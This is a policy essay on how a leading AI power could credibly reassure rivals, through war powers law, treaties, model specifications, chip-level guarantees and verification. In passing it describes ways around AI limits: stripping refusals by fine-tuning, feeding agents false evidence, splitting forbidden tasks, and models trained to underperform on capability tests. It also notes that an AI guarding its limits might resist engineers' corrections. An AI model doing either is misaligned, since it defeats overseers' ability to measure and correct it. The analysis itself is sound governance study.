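The law may not apply to an attack by unmanned weapons. On September 2, 2025, the Trump administration began bombing boats it accused of smuggling drugs, and within two months it had carried out 15 strikes and killed 65 people. As the 60-day limit approached, the Justice Department reportedly told legislators that the strikes were not hostilities. A senior official told the Washington Examiner that the law covered "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way" (*Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated*). Drones had carried out most of the strikes,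 and the ships that launched them were too far away for anyone on the boats to endanger their crews.

*Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*, an essay in the law and national security publication Just Security, makes a strong case that this reading is wrong. The committee that drafted the law chose "hostilities" because it was broader than "armed conflict". Presidents of both parties had also reported missile strikes as hostilities when American forces were in little danger. But the Obama administration had made a related argument about Libya in 2011, citing the limited risk of escalation and of harm to American forces.

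Under this reasoning, the safer an attack is for the attacker, the less control Congress has over it. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage could, by definition, attack without suffering unacceptable damage, so its lawyers could argue that the law did not apply even to disarming a great power.

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but the executive branch interprets this narrowly too. Its lawyers ask whether an operation's nature, scope and duration would make it a war "in the constitutional sense". They treat ground troops, heavy American casualties and long campaigns as signs of war, and a quick strike by machines might involve none of these. The test can also be very flexible. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration’s Theory of Constitutional War Powers*, a December 2025 memo on seizing Venezuela's president stated only that President Trump "likely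 could conclude" that the operation was not a war. The operation used ground forces and more than 150 aircraft.

Even a long war can continue against the wishes of Congress. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. In June both chambers passed a resolution directing the president to end American military action, as Zengerle (2026) reported in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*. The White House replied that the resolution had no legal force because it had not gone to the president for signature or veto. A 1983 Supreme Court ruling supports that view. The White House also said that an April ceasefire had already ended the hostilities.

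The fighting later resumed. *Efforts to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution and the Meaning of "Hostilities"* (2026), by the Quaker lobbying group FCNL, describes how presidents treat attacks on the same country as separate events, each with its own 60-day limit. In September another attempt to restrict the war failed in the Senate, 49 to 50, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*.

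The Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. They still lack the votes to override a veto, as Anderson (2026) explains in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, and may have to attach limits to bills the president is reluctant to veto. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a president can block ordinary legislation ending or limiting a war with the support of 34 of the 100 senators.

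Secret operations would be harder still for Congress to restrain. The table shows the main gaps and the changes that Patell and Guest suggest.

| Law | Main requirement | How a strike could escape it | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| War powers | The president reports within 48 hours and stops after 60 days without approval | It ends within hours, or lawyers decide that unmanned force does not count | Require the president to consult Congress before attacking another state |
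| Covert action | The president normally tells the intelligence committees before the operation begins | The president tells only eight senior members, or tells the committees afterwards "in a timely fashion" | Set a firm deadline and inform more committees |
| Secret weapons programs | The Pentagon reports on them to Congress | The defense secretary limits the information to a few committee leaders and staff | Ban this exception for weapons developed with AI |

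New laws could leave similar gaps. A 2014 bill would have covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted more than a week or that the president expected to last that long. An automated strike might meet neither condition. A better law would define the attack by its purpose. It could require approval for any operation meant to disable another country's nuclear forces, whatever weapons it used and however long it took. Congress has not enacted any of the three war powers bills from 2014, 2021 and 2023 that Patell and Guest cite.

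Changing the rules on secret weapons could also alarm the rival. If the Pentagon suddenly promised closer oversight of weapons developed with AI, Chinese officials might conclude that such weapons were nearly ready.

Congress has more power over operations that need new funding. In June the administration was expected to ask for tens of billions of dollars for the Iran war, which Congress could refuse. A disarming strike with weapons the military already owned would not need a new appropriation. Congress could impeach the president afterwards, but that would not restore the target's means of defense.

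Domestic law is therefore most useful before an attack. If more legislators and officials have to know about a plan, one of them is more likely to object or make it public. That might restrain a divided or unsure government, but it would do little if Congress and the president both wanted to use the country's advantage.

### Staying open to punishment

The rival could also impose the penalty itself if the leader left something valuable within its reach. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller accepts that a state can reassure its rivals by remaining vulnerable to punishment. But the rivals have to believe they will still be able to do enough harm to deter that state. A data center that China could destroy today offers little reassurance if the United States will be able to shoot down Chinese missiles by the time it is tempted to attack.

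Nuclear weapons meet this requirement better than most threats because a few warheads can do so much damage. Suppose domination is worth 100 to the leader, and it would lose 1,000 from nuclear retaliation. A 10 percent chance of retaliation would cancel the gain. If the rival could destroy only data centers worth 125, it would need an 80 percent chance of success to have the same effect.

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to preserve this kind of vulnerability by strictly limiting their missile defenses, so that neither could expect to attack and escape retaliation. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew to build wider defenses. Mueller attributes the two countries' mutual vulnerability much more to the difficulty of missile defense than to any American enthusiasm for being vulnerable. An AI leader that overcame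 that difficulty would be much more tempted to withdraw from such a treaty.

Fearon's chapter in the same volume gives some reason to think that the difficulty will remain. Even if AI produced a nearly perfect missile shield, a rival could smuggle nuclear devices into the leader's country in advance or release underwater drones near its ports. The leader would then remain open to punishment without having to make itself vulnerable on purpose.

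AI infrastructure would be harder to use as a hostage. Mueller points out that the American AI industry is large, has many spare parts and belongs to several private companies, so making it vulnerable enough would be difficult both physically and politically. Companies would be reluctant to leave their most expensive buildings undefended to make a government's promise believable.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues shows what deliberate exposure might involve. Members would keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, at declared sites. They would update these declarations at least every 90 days and try to keep AI chips apart from other computers. One purpose is to make it credible that others could disable the chips if a member broke the agreement. There is a precedent in the 1991 START I treaty, under which the United States and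 the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons.

Such a list would also help anyone planning an unprovoked attack. A rival could use it to cripple the leader's AI industry before the leader had broken any promise, or could threaten to do so in a dispute over Taiwan. Terrorists and other states might find the same sites easier to attack. The leader would struggle to protect its data centers from everyone except the rival, because walls and guards that stop one country's saboteurs will usually stop another's.

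Exposure therefore conflicts with Mazarr's advice to make the AI industry hard to destroy. Protecting the industry makes an early attack by the rival less likely to succeed, but it also weakens the rival's ability to punish the leader for later aggression. A leader that worries mainly about sabotage during the race has good reason to choose protection. It could still leave the rival able to retaliate with nuclear weapons, which would be a more severe punishment and would not require leaving any data center undefended.

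### Ikenberry's case for binding institutions

After 1945 the United States was far stronger than its partners, yet many of them chose to work with it instead of uniting against it. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry, in *After victory* (2001), attributes this partly to institutions that limited how the United States could use its power. After a major war, weaker states fear that the winner will use its unusual advantage to dominate them, or that it will abandon them. The winner can calm these fears by accepting common rules and giving weaker states a say in its decisions. In return, the weaker states accept its leadership, and the winner gains an order that may last after its power has declined.

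Ikenberry compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. After defeating Napoleon, Britain restrained its power and received the other great powers' commitment to a new order. Roland (2003), in a review of Ikenberry's book, summarizes that order as permanent diplomacy by conference. After the First World War, President Wilson proposed the League of Nations, but the Senate refused to let the United States join. The institutions that followed the Second World War, such as NATO, tied their members together much more closely. As governments and armies adapt to such arrangements, leaving becomes more disruptive, so the arrangements can restrain states more over time.

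The survival of these institutions is the best evidence for Ikenberry's view. Many theorists expected American alliances to weaken once the Soviet threat was gone. In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, Ikenberry argued that these theorists had overlooked how strongly institutions can bind their members. NATO later expanded.

But institutions can also last because they suit the strongest member. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's account of strategic restraint but doubted that bodies like NATO and the World Trade Organization limit a dominant state's power. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without the Security Council's authorization and over the objections of France and Germany, two of its NATO allies. Ikenberry (2019), in *Reflections on After victory*, says readers should judge his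 argument against that war and other developments. The United States later blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals court, and from December 2019 the court had too few judges to hear new cases.

These episodes suggest that institutions leave a strong state worse off if it ignores others, but cannot stop it when it cares enough about the matter. It loses by ignoring them largely because it needs their bases, markets and support. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage would need these much less. The institutions of 1945 also bound the United States mainly to its friends. The Soviet Union stayed outside most of those institutions and relied for protection on its own army, and soon on its atomic bomb.

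Allies could still restrain an AI leader while it depended on them. Mueller suggests that even a multinational AI project without China might reassure Beijing, if American allies seemed likely to moderate what the United States did. These allies would have some leverage, since the United States relies on Taiwanese factories for its most advanced chips and on a Dutch company for the machines that make them. But an American government that resented this dependence could spend several years building its own factories, and the allies would lose leverage as those factories opened.

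## Removing the leader's ability to break its promise

A leader facing penalties can still choose to accept them and pursue domination. A foreclosure guarantee would remove that choice by making future aggression impossible or very difficult. Gorbachev's destruction of Soviet missiles had some of this effect. A rival that was certain of such a guarantee would not have to judge the intentions of the leader or of later governments.

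Patell and Guest distinguish two kinds of limit on AI. A limit on capabilities means the leader's AI systems cannot do certain things, such as design a weapon that would disarm a nuclear power. A limit on propensities means the systems could do these things but will reliably refuse, even if the government orders them to.

Dangerous capabilities tend to appear as a by-product of general ability, so a developer would have to find and suppress them. A model that knew too little about physics or computer security to threaten a nuclear arsenal would also be less useful to ordinary engineers. The developer could instead limit the model's propensities, so that it refuses to use its dangerous abilities. This would keep the useful abilities, but the dangerous ones would remain too, and an aggressive government would only have to get around the refusal.

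### Writing sovereignty into model specifications

A model specification, which some companies call a constitution, describes how a developer wants its AI to behave, and the developer trains the model to follow it. Patell and Guest suggest adding a rule to respect other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised to do in the UN Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué. A model that followed this rule would refuse to help overthrow a foreign government.

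The government could make the rule harder to drop by announcing any change to the specification, auditing each removal of the limits and letting very few people use unrestricted versions. More people would then have to know about a plan to use the AI for aggression, and one of them might object.

This is still far from a guarantee. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and users often get forbidden answers. Anyone who has the model's weights can also remove the refusals cheaply with further training. The American government could get the weights from a company, so the limit would be weakest against the actor that a rival most needs it to restrain.

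A rival might still learn something about American aims from the rule. But companies already want their models to follow specifications, so the rival would learn little from seeing them spend money on the problem.

### AI that follows treaties

Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose that a state's AI agents should follow a treaty it has negotiated with other states. The agents would normally obey their operators but would refuse any action that violated the treaty. Before acting, an agent would consider whether its plan raised a treaty problem, decide whether the plan was lawful, and stop if it was not.

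This approach is attractive because AI agents would enforce the leader's promise themselves. A government might one day run millions of agents in its armed forces, intelligence services and ministries, and inspectors could not watch them all without learning the government's secrets. If the agents refused unlawful orders, the rival would need to check only how the government had built them. The same method could help enforce a promise to share the benefits of AI after the leader no longer wanted to keep it.

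*Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies a technical gap in this plan, which assumes that an AI can judge legality. Human lawyers often disagree about the same questions. The UN Charter allows self-defense, including the defense of another country, and the United States partly justified its 2025 strikes on Iran on that basis. Patell and Guest note that the United States could use the same argument to justify attacking a rival. An agent that applied the Charter conscientiously might then agree to help with the attack.

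Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that states could write special rules for interpreting treaties or set up a tribunal. A tribunal could settle what a treaty means, but an agent would still depend on its operators for much of its information. The operators could give it false evidence of an enemy attack. They could also split a forbidden operation into tasks that each looked harmless, for example by having one agent track submarines and another calculate flight times.

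A narrow ban would be harder to evade than a general duty to respect sovereignty. A treaty could forbid helping to disable another country's nuclear forces, whatever the reason. The agent would then not have to decide who had started a war, although it might still fail to recognize that it was taking part in one. The leader could also run other agents that followed no treaty, so the rival would need assurance about those.

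### Chips that enforce agreed rules

Every AI system needs chips, so a limit built into the chips could cover even models that developers had not trained to refuse anything. Under a proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, each AI chip would have a second processor inside a tamper-resistant casing. This guarantee processor could provide evidence of what the chip had done, or block work that broke agreed rules. For example, it could stop the chip from training a very large model that had not passed safety tests.

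In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie describe how such rules could bind governments. The chips would accept a new rule only if all participating states, or a large share of them, had signed it cryptographically. No single state could cancel the rules for chips it already owned. A state could build unrestricted chips instead, but that would take time.

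Each bloc would worry that the other had hidden a weakness in the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each could supply its own guarantee processor. All data would pass through both, and the chip would lock if their outputs differed. The blocs could also nest one's casing inside the other's. This duplication might raise the extra cost from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price.

Inspectors would also take finished chips apart to look for tampering. If they examined one chip in every thousand, they would have about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one from a batch of 1,000 altered chips. That might deter a government that needed many altered chips to train a new model, but a government that wanted to copy an existing model out of the protected system might need only one, and inspectors would have only a 0.1 percent chance of picking it.

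In the worst failure, the leader would secretly find a flaw that let it unlock most of its own chips, then refuse to sign any update. Its rival's chips would stay locked while the leader's ran freely. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that even the possibility of this could make enforced rules unacceptable to important states.

Aarne and Petrie think a simpler agreement, in which the chips report what they are doing but do not block anything, would probably be more stable. Either state could break the rules at any moment, but the other would see it and could respond at once, so the first would gain only a small lead. Enforced rules would be better if even a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage, but they do not currently find that plausible. The simpler agreement protects the rival by giving it time to react, and only while it is still strong enough for its reaction to matter,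 so it is not really a foreclosure guarantee.

### Holding the leader back to preserve a balance

The same chips could support two very different promises. With a sovereignty guarantee, the leader could become far stronger than its rivals but would give up the means of threatening their survival. With a balance-of-power guarantee, it would not be allowed to get too far ahead in the first place. Aarne and Petrie describe several ways to provide the second:

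- **Limits on inputs:** The chips could enforce a maximum amount of computing or data for each model. States could also limit their total number of chips, which would require tracking chips but no special hardware. Better methods would still let a state do more with the same chips.
- **Limits on results:** A state would have to stop when its models reached an agreed level of ability. This addresses the danger more directly, but developers could train a model to do badly on the tests.
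- **Shared models:** The leader would have to give its rival the use of its best models.
- **Mutual vetoes:** Each side could withhold a license that the other's chips needed to keep running. The side that was behind could use this to demand a slower pace or a share of the technology.

Shared models would also prevent the leader from withdrawing access, as it can with ordinary offers. A model could run on protected chips in the rival's own data centers, where the rival could use it privately for as long as it liked. The chips would prevent the rival from copying the weights or removing the safeguards. The United States might accept this more readily than letting China download a model without restrictions.

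In the bargaining model, a balance-of-power guarantee prevents the shift in power that causes the commitment problem. A sovereignty guarantee allows the shift and relies on the limits to hold afterward. Aarne and Petrie point out that the leader could at first rule out only foreseeable dangerous technologies. By the time others appeared, the rival might be too weak to demand new limits. States that are behind would therefore prefer to bargain for a balance early, while they still have military and economic leverage, but leaders would much prefer to offer a sovereignty guarantee.

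Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to test whether two states would keep to an agreement that preserved the balance. Suppose each state values winning the race 1.5 times as much as the existing balance, and the first to break the agreement would have a 75 percent chance of winning. In the model, a 10 percent risk of catastrophe in the renewed race could then be enough to keep both in the agreement.

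Whether racing is better than keeping the agreement depends heavily on the odds. As a rough calculation, if the balance is worth 1, victory is worth 1.5, and defeat and catastrophe are both worth nothing, then racing with a 75 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent risk of catastrophe is worth 1.5 × 0.75 × 0.9, or about 1.01. That is almost the same as keeping the agreement. If catastrophe is worse than defeat, keeping the agreement is better. But if the first to cheat would have a 95 percent chance of winning, the risk of catastrophe would have to be about 30 percent to make the two options roughly equal. A balance is therefore easiest to preserve before either side can expect a quick and certain victory.

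### Weapons that can only defend

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 1987 that new technology could separate defense from attack. Armies have always needed weapons useful for both, but a weapon that could sense its surroundings might be built to work only under certain conditions. He called such weapons active shields. One version would fire only after an enemy had attacked. A simpler version would use geofencing, meaning it would work only in set places.

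American nuclear weapons already have locks, called permissive action links, that prevent anyone from using them without authorization. These locks restrain individual officers but not the government, which holds the codes. An active shield would have to restrain the government as well.

According to Patell and Guest, a rival would need to believe that the weapons contain the promised limits and that the leader cannot remove those limits or secretly build unrestricted replacements. The rival would also need to believe that active shields make up enough of the leader's arsenal that the leader could not attack with the rest.

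The weapons would also have to be hard to fool. The leader might fake an attack on itself to unlock them, while the rival might hide a real attack to keep them locked. In negotiations, each side would favor conditions that it secretly knew how to fake. Geofencing reduces this problem because a weapon only has to determine its own location, which is much easier than determining who started a war.

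But geofencing can also take away the power to retaliate. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman III, an American nuclear missile, that would disable itself when it entered an adversary's airspace. The United States could not use it to start a nuclear war with that adversary or to answer a nuclear attack. It would want to keep other missiles for retaliation, so its rival would again have only an American promise not to fire them first. Geofencing makes more sense for short-range weapons such as drones and air defenses, which can protect a country without leaving it.

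Even weapons that stay on a country's own territory can help it attack others. Missile defenses, for example, reduce its fear of retaliation. A purely defensive system could therefore be one of the most threatening things the leader could build.

Aarne and Petrie consider whether an AI controlling drones could learn to refuse offensive missions. They count this among their most speculative ideas. It is unclear, for example, whether destroying missile launchers inside the enemy's territory would count as defense. A chip may not even be able to detect that it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is carrying parcels or bombs. The leader might also replace the restricted chip with an ordinary one once a war began.

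### What a rival would have to check

All these proposals depend on the rival being able to confirm three things:

1. The leader's known AI systems have the promised limits.
2. Nobody has removed the limits since the last check.
3. The leader has no secret systems without them.

The first is harder to confirm for AI than for most weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors could tell types of missile apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No instrument can measure whether an AI will refuse an order. Researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet provide evidence that all experts would accept. Inspectors can test a model with thousands of requests, but the leader might later find one they had not tried.

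Inspectors would also have to keep checking, because the leader could remove a model's refusals soon after they left. This makes limits on propensities particularly hard to verify. Even if the leader had too few chips to train a new model, a hidden copy of a capable one would be dangerous, since removing its safeguards and running it would take far less computing power. If the leader had never built a model with the dangerous abilities, inspectors could concentrate on finding large training projects.

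The third point requires proof that something does not exist. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data center must be before other countries are likely to miss it. The table combines its findings with the time each site would need to reach the limit Scher and colleagues proposed, 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. As before, it assumes that each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations per second.

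| Chips (Nvidia H100 or equivalent) | Power | What others could see | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment, usually visible to satellites | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment much like that of other buildings | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Possibly just a 12-meter container | 4 months |

These findings apply to a state that is not trying to hide. If a state did try, Koopmanschap and Barten think others could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though one at the upper end would be hard to hide. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

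Tracking new chips is easier because so few companies can make them. A state could still claim to have lost chips that it had moved to a secret site. If the chips needed regular licenses, the other side could ask for proof that the missing chips no longer received them.

### How far verification had come by 2026

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a state uses its AI chips. One uses security features inside the chips. Two would use separate devices to record either the data passing between chips or physical signs such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies.

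The methods that rely on people could start soonest, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. A cheating state would cheat where it was least likely to be caught. If inspectors had a 95 percent chance of catching misuse at a known site but only a 20 percent chance of finding a secret one, the state would build a secret site.

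Their methods are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Some might detect smaller uses of a powerful model, but a team planning a cyberattack or designing a weapon might need so few chips that it would escape notice.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) estimates what states could verify in 2025 and after five years of serious effort.

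| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool AI resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

The estimates are encouraging for rules on training but much less so for active shields. Data centers stay in one place and can run special monitoring equipment. Weapons move around, and armies don't want their enemies to know how those weapons work.

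Harack and colleagues assumed that inspectors would have to check even secret military computing without seeing it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, explains one way to do this:

1. The state runs its AI on chips that produce a cryptographic commitment, a kind of fingerprint that identifies data without revealing it.
2. It later takes the data to a neutral data center that both sides guard.
3. Computers there confirm that the data matches the fingerprint and run the agreed tests.
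4. The other side learns the results but never sees the data.

A simpler version already works. The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have shown that several organizations can inspect a program together and then run it on one another's private data. They used confidential computing, a commercial technology that keeps data secret while a chip processes it. Harack warns that the technology's designers did not build it to withstand the United States or China. He expects a more complete system to take a few years, about the same estimate he and his co-authors gave nine months earlier.

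More recent papers develop parts of the system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) contains a schematic design for a device to record all the data entering and leaving a group of chips. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used measurements of the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip to check what it was doing. The tests included cases of training hidden inside work declared as ordinary use of a model. A rival would fear this kind of cheating, but the tests were on a single chip, while a real data center might have 100,000 chips and an owner with a government's resources.

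States could also practice on a less ambitious problem. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that checks on exported chips could prepare the way for later agreements. For example, trusted servers could confirm that a chip is in the right country by timing its replies. Inspectors can already visit data centers, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that visits take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring, and that the most demanding audits, designed to catch active deception, are not yet feasible.

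If both governments started working seriously on monitoring, a rival could learn a good deal about the leader's large, declared data centers within a few years. It could be much less sure about small or secret sites. The leader could also gain a dangerous advantage before the monitoring system was ready.

### Weapons that no longer need the AI

Even perfect limits on AI would not cover everything that people made with its help. Suppose an AI helps scientists develop better sensors for studying the ocean. The navy might then use those sensors, without the AI's help, to find a rival's nuclear submarines. The rival would lose part of its deterrent even though the AI had kept its promise never to help with a first strike.

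The leader could forbid its AI from doing any research that might have military uses, but that would exclude much of physics, chemistry and engineering. The leader would lose many of the benefits that made AI worth developing. Patell and Guest think such broad limits might be too great a sacrifice as well as technically difficult.

Countries could also limit the resulting weapons. They could ban large missile defenses, for example, and check for them without special chips, as they did under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. This works best for large weapons that people can foresee. To rule out unexpected inventions, inspectors might have to watch a country's entire research system. Aarne and Petrie suggest this could become less far-fetched if AI running on monitored chips eventually did most of the research, but it would still be very intrusive.

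### Limits that have to survive each new generation

AI systems already help to build their successors. A model that would never help attack another country might still help train a successor that would. Patell and Guest suggest that each model could refuse to work on a successor unless it had the same limits, including this refusal.

The limits would then have to survive each new generation of models. If each generation had a 95 percent chance of keeping them, they would have only about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten generations. Researchers could also build the next model themselves, or with an older model that lacked the limits.

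Chips could help by blocking the training of any model that lacked the limits, but they would need a reliable test for those limits. States could also restrict the research itself. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would use interviews and whistleblowers to check for banned work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which explores such methods, acknowledges that publishing the methods could also help people evade them.

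Progress in AI would make violations harder to find over time. If better methods let a developer build a dangerous model with 1,000 chips instead of 10,000, satellites would be much less likely to spot the site. Slowing research on such methods would therefore help preserve inspectors' ability to find violations and limit what the leader could build.

### The price of a promise nobody can break

If these problems were solved, the leader could make limits that lasted indefinitely, but this would create a different danger. Developers need to be able to change an AI's goals when they discover a mistake. An AI that protected its limits against a future aggressive president might also resist engineers trying to repair a serious fault. Patell and Guest warn that the same technology could preserve badly chosen or malicious principles as easily as respect for sovereignty.

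Even a well-meant rule could cause harm in cases its drafters had not considered. An absolute ban on using force inside another country would prevent a disarming strike, but it would also prevent a rescue mission that the Security Council had approved. Exceptions would make the rule more humane, but an aggressor could exploit them.

Control over the chips could also become a source of power, since officials could shut down a newspaper's or an opposition party's computers if every chip needed a government license. Aarne and Petrie would limit the system to specialized AI chips, require several states to agree before anyone could disable a chip, and always allow a basic amount of computing. These protections are sensible, but a government that wanted to cheat could also use any small groups of chips left unrestricted.

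The two governments could let the rules expire unless both renewed them, but an aggressive leader could then refuse to renew them and wait for them to lapse. Letting the governments change the rules only if both agree is probably a better compromise, because neither could free itself alone and they could still correct a mistake that harmed them both. But a government that benefited from a mistake could refuse to correct it.

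## How much reassurance a rival needs

A rival needs only enough confidence in its safety to prefer waiting to attacking, so assurances can work without being unbreakable. Patell and Guest concede that their measures would probably not fully reassure a government convinced that the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to destroy other states. But few governments would be convinced of all that, and any doubt makes them easier to reassure.

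### Three doubts that help the leader

A rival might doubt that AI can give any state a decisive advantage, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy the rival. Patell and Guest list these doubts without putting numbers on them. In their analysis of leaders whose aims might change, the rival waits if the risk is no larger than the cost of war divided by the loss from domination. That condition extends to all three doubts:

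d × g × a ≤ c / V_B

Here d is the chance that a decisive advantage is possible, g is the chance that the leader gets it if it is possible, and a is the chance that the leader then abuses it.

The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates of what any government believes. As before, the rival would lose 10 from a war and 100 from domination, so it waits if the three chances multiply to 0.1 or less. Suppose it puts the first two at 0.5 each and the chance of abuse at 0.3. The product is 0.075, so waiting has an expected loss of 7.5 and the rival does not attack. If it became certain of the first two, the expected loss would rise to 30 and it would attack, unless the leader could lower the chance of abuse to 0.1.

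| Chance that a decisive advantage is possible | Chance that the leader gets it | Highest chance of abuse at which the rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | about 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

A rival with the beliefs in the top row would wait even if it were sure that the leader meant to dominate it. Evidence about the technology, like promises, can therefore keep the peace.

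A rival's fear could also grow suddenly, because one event can remove several doubts at once. An American breakthrough would make a decisive advantage look more feasible and American success more likely, and secrecy about it might make Washington look more hostile. If the rival's estimates of these three probabilities rose from 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, its expected loss from waiting would more than triple, from 7.5 to about 26. A leader that had offered just enough reassurance for the rival's earlier beliefs would then be offering too little.

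### Nuclear retaliation in a world with advanced AI

Whether a decisive advantage is possible depends mainly on nuclear weapons. Fearon, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AI is unlikely to let any state escape nuclear retaliation. A state could escape it only by destroying an opponent's whole arsenal at once or stopping nearly everything the opponent launched.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them against the real target. If a country had 100 launchers and the attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all would be only about 37 percent. Even at 99.9 percent for each launcher, there would be nearly a 10 percent chance that at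 least one survived.

A cyberattack on the command system might disable many weapons at once, avoiding this arithmetic. Fearon replies that states can better isolate these systems from outside networks. Any loss of communications would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

The defender also has many ways to respond. It could build decoys, move its weapons at random, or keep missile submarines in large inland lakes, where an enemy's antisubmarine forces could not reach them. Russia has developed a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defenses. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop smuggled bombs or underwater drones, two examples Fearon gives.

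If Fearon is right, AI-driven economic growth would not give the leading state much power over another nuclear state's survival. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

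*Superintelligence Strategy* takes the opposite view. It predicts that superintelligence will speed up all military invention, which might make the oceans transparent, reveal every mobile launcher or produce a working missile shield. It also describes "subnuclear dominance", in which a state subdues its adversaries without touching their nuclear forces, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks their infrastructure. Such a weapon could be devastating even if Fearon is right about disarming strikes.

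Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, takes a position between the two. He thinks a large enough lead could bring military dominance, but that even an early superintelligence would have trouble neutralizing a nuclear arsenal, because dozens of warheads might survive.

Fearon has the stronger case on disarming strikes, since hiding a few weapons is much easier than finding them all. His case is weaker on inventions nobody has thought of yet, and he admits he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. He also accepts that AI could weaken today's nuclear forces for a time, and that the rush to restore them would be dangerous. A rival could reasonably think a decisive advantage is unlikely but possible.

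### Sudden or gradual arrival

The rival's decision also depends on how much warning it expects. If the danger will grow slowly, the rival can watch and act later. But if the leader could go from a modest lead to dominance within weeks, waiting might mean giving up the last chance to act.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields. Some subjects, such as biology and strategic decision-making, may be too complicated for more intelligence to bring proportionate gains. Scientists would still have to test discoveries, and factories would have to make the products, so many advantages could take years to matter.

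*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a hypothetical company that builds an AI able to do world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, then makes 10,000 copies of it. If this sped up progress only tenfold overall, the company would do a decade's work in a year. A country that started six months before its rival would then be five years ahead at the old pace by the time the rival began.

Both accounts may be partly right. Software could improve very quickly while submarines, sensors and interceptors still took years to build. The rival would then have some time between learning of the breakthrough and facing the new weapons, and could use it to negotiate, protect its arsenal or attack. Cyberweapons are the main exception, because the leader could use them without building any factories.

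Delaney points out that the leader may be in the most danger if its progress takes months or years, which could give China both a reason to attack and the time to do it. Much faster progress might take China by surprise, and much slower progress might never produce a decisive lead.

### What Chinese leaders seem to believe

Mueller argues in his chapter of the same volume that leaders' beliefs about the rate of progress matter more for peace than the actual rate. A government may attack because it wrongly expects a disarming strike, or hold back because it wrongly thinks itself safe. Fearon's argument can therefore prevent a war only if officials in Beijing find it convincing.

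The available evidence suggests that Chinese officials do not see the contest as close to a decisive moment. According to Mazarr, most reports on Chinese official views agree that experts there expect gradual competition and see no profound strategic defeat approaching. These experts consider putting AI to use as important as having the best model, and they expect open models to win China lasting influence abroad. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is consistent with this view, setting targets for spreading AI through the economy. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence.

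This evidence is limited, partly because Mazarr and Delaney describe Chinese views at second hand, and what experts tell foreigners may differ from what generals tell the leadership in private. The military researchers who treated AlphaGo as a sign of American power seem to have taken the technology seriously very early. Mazarr's essay dates from February 2026, and he accepts that views could change if one clear threshold forced either side to confront the possibility of defeat.

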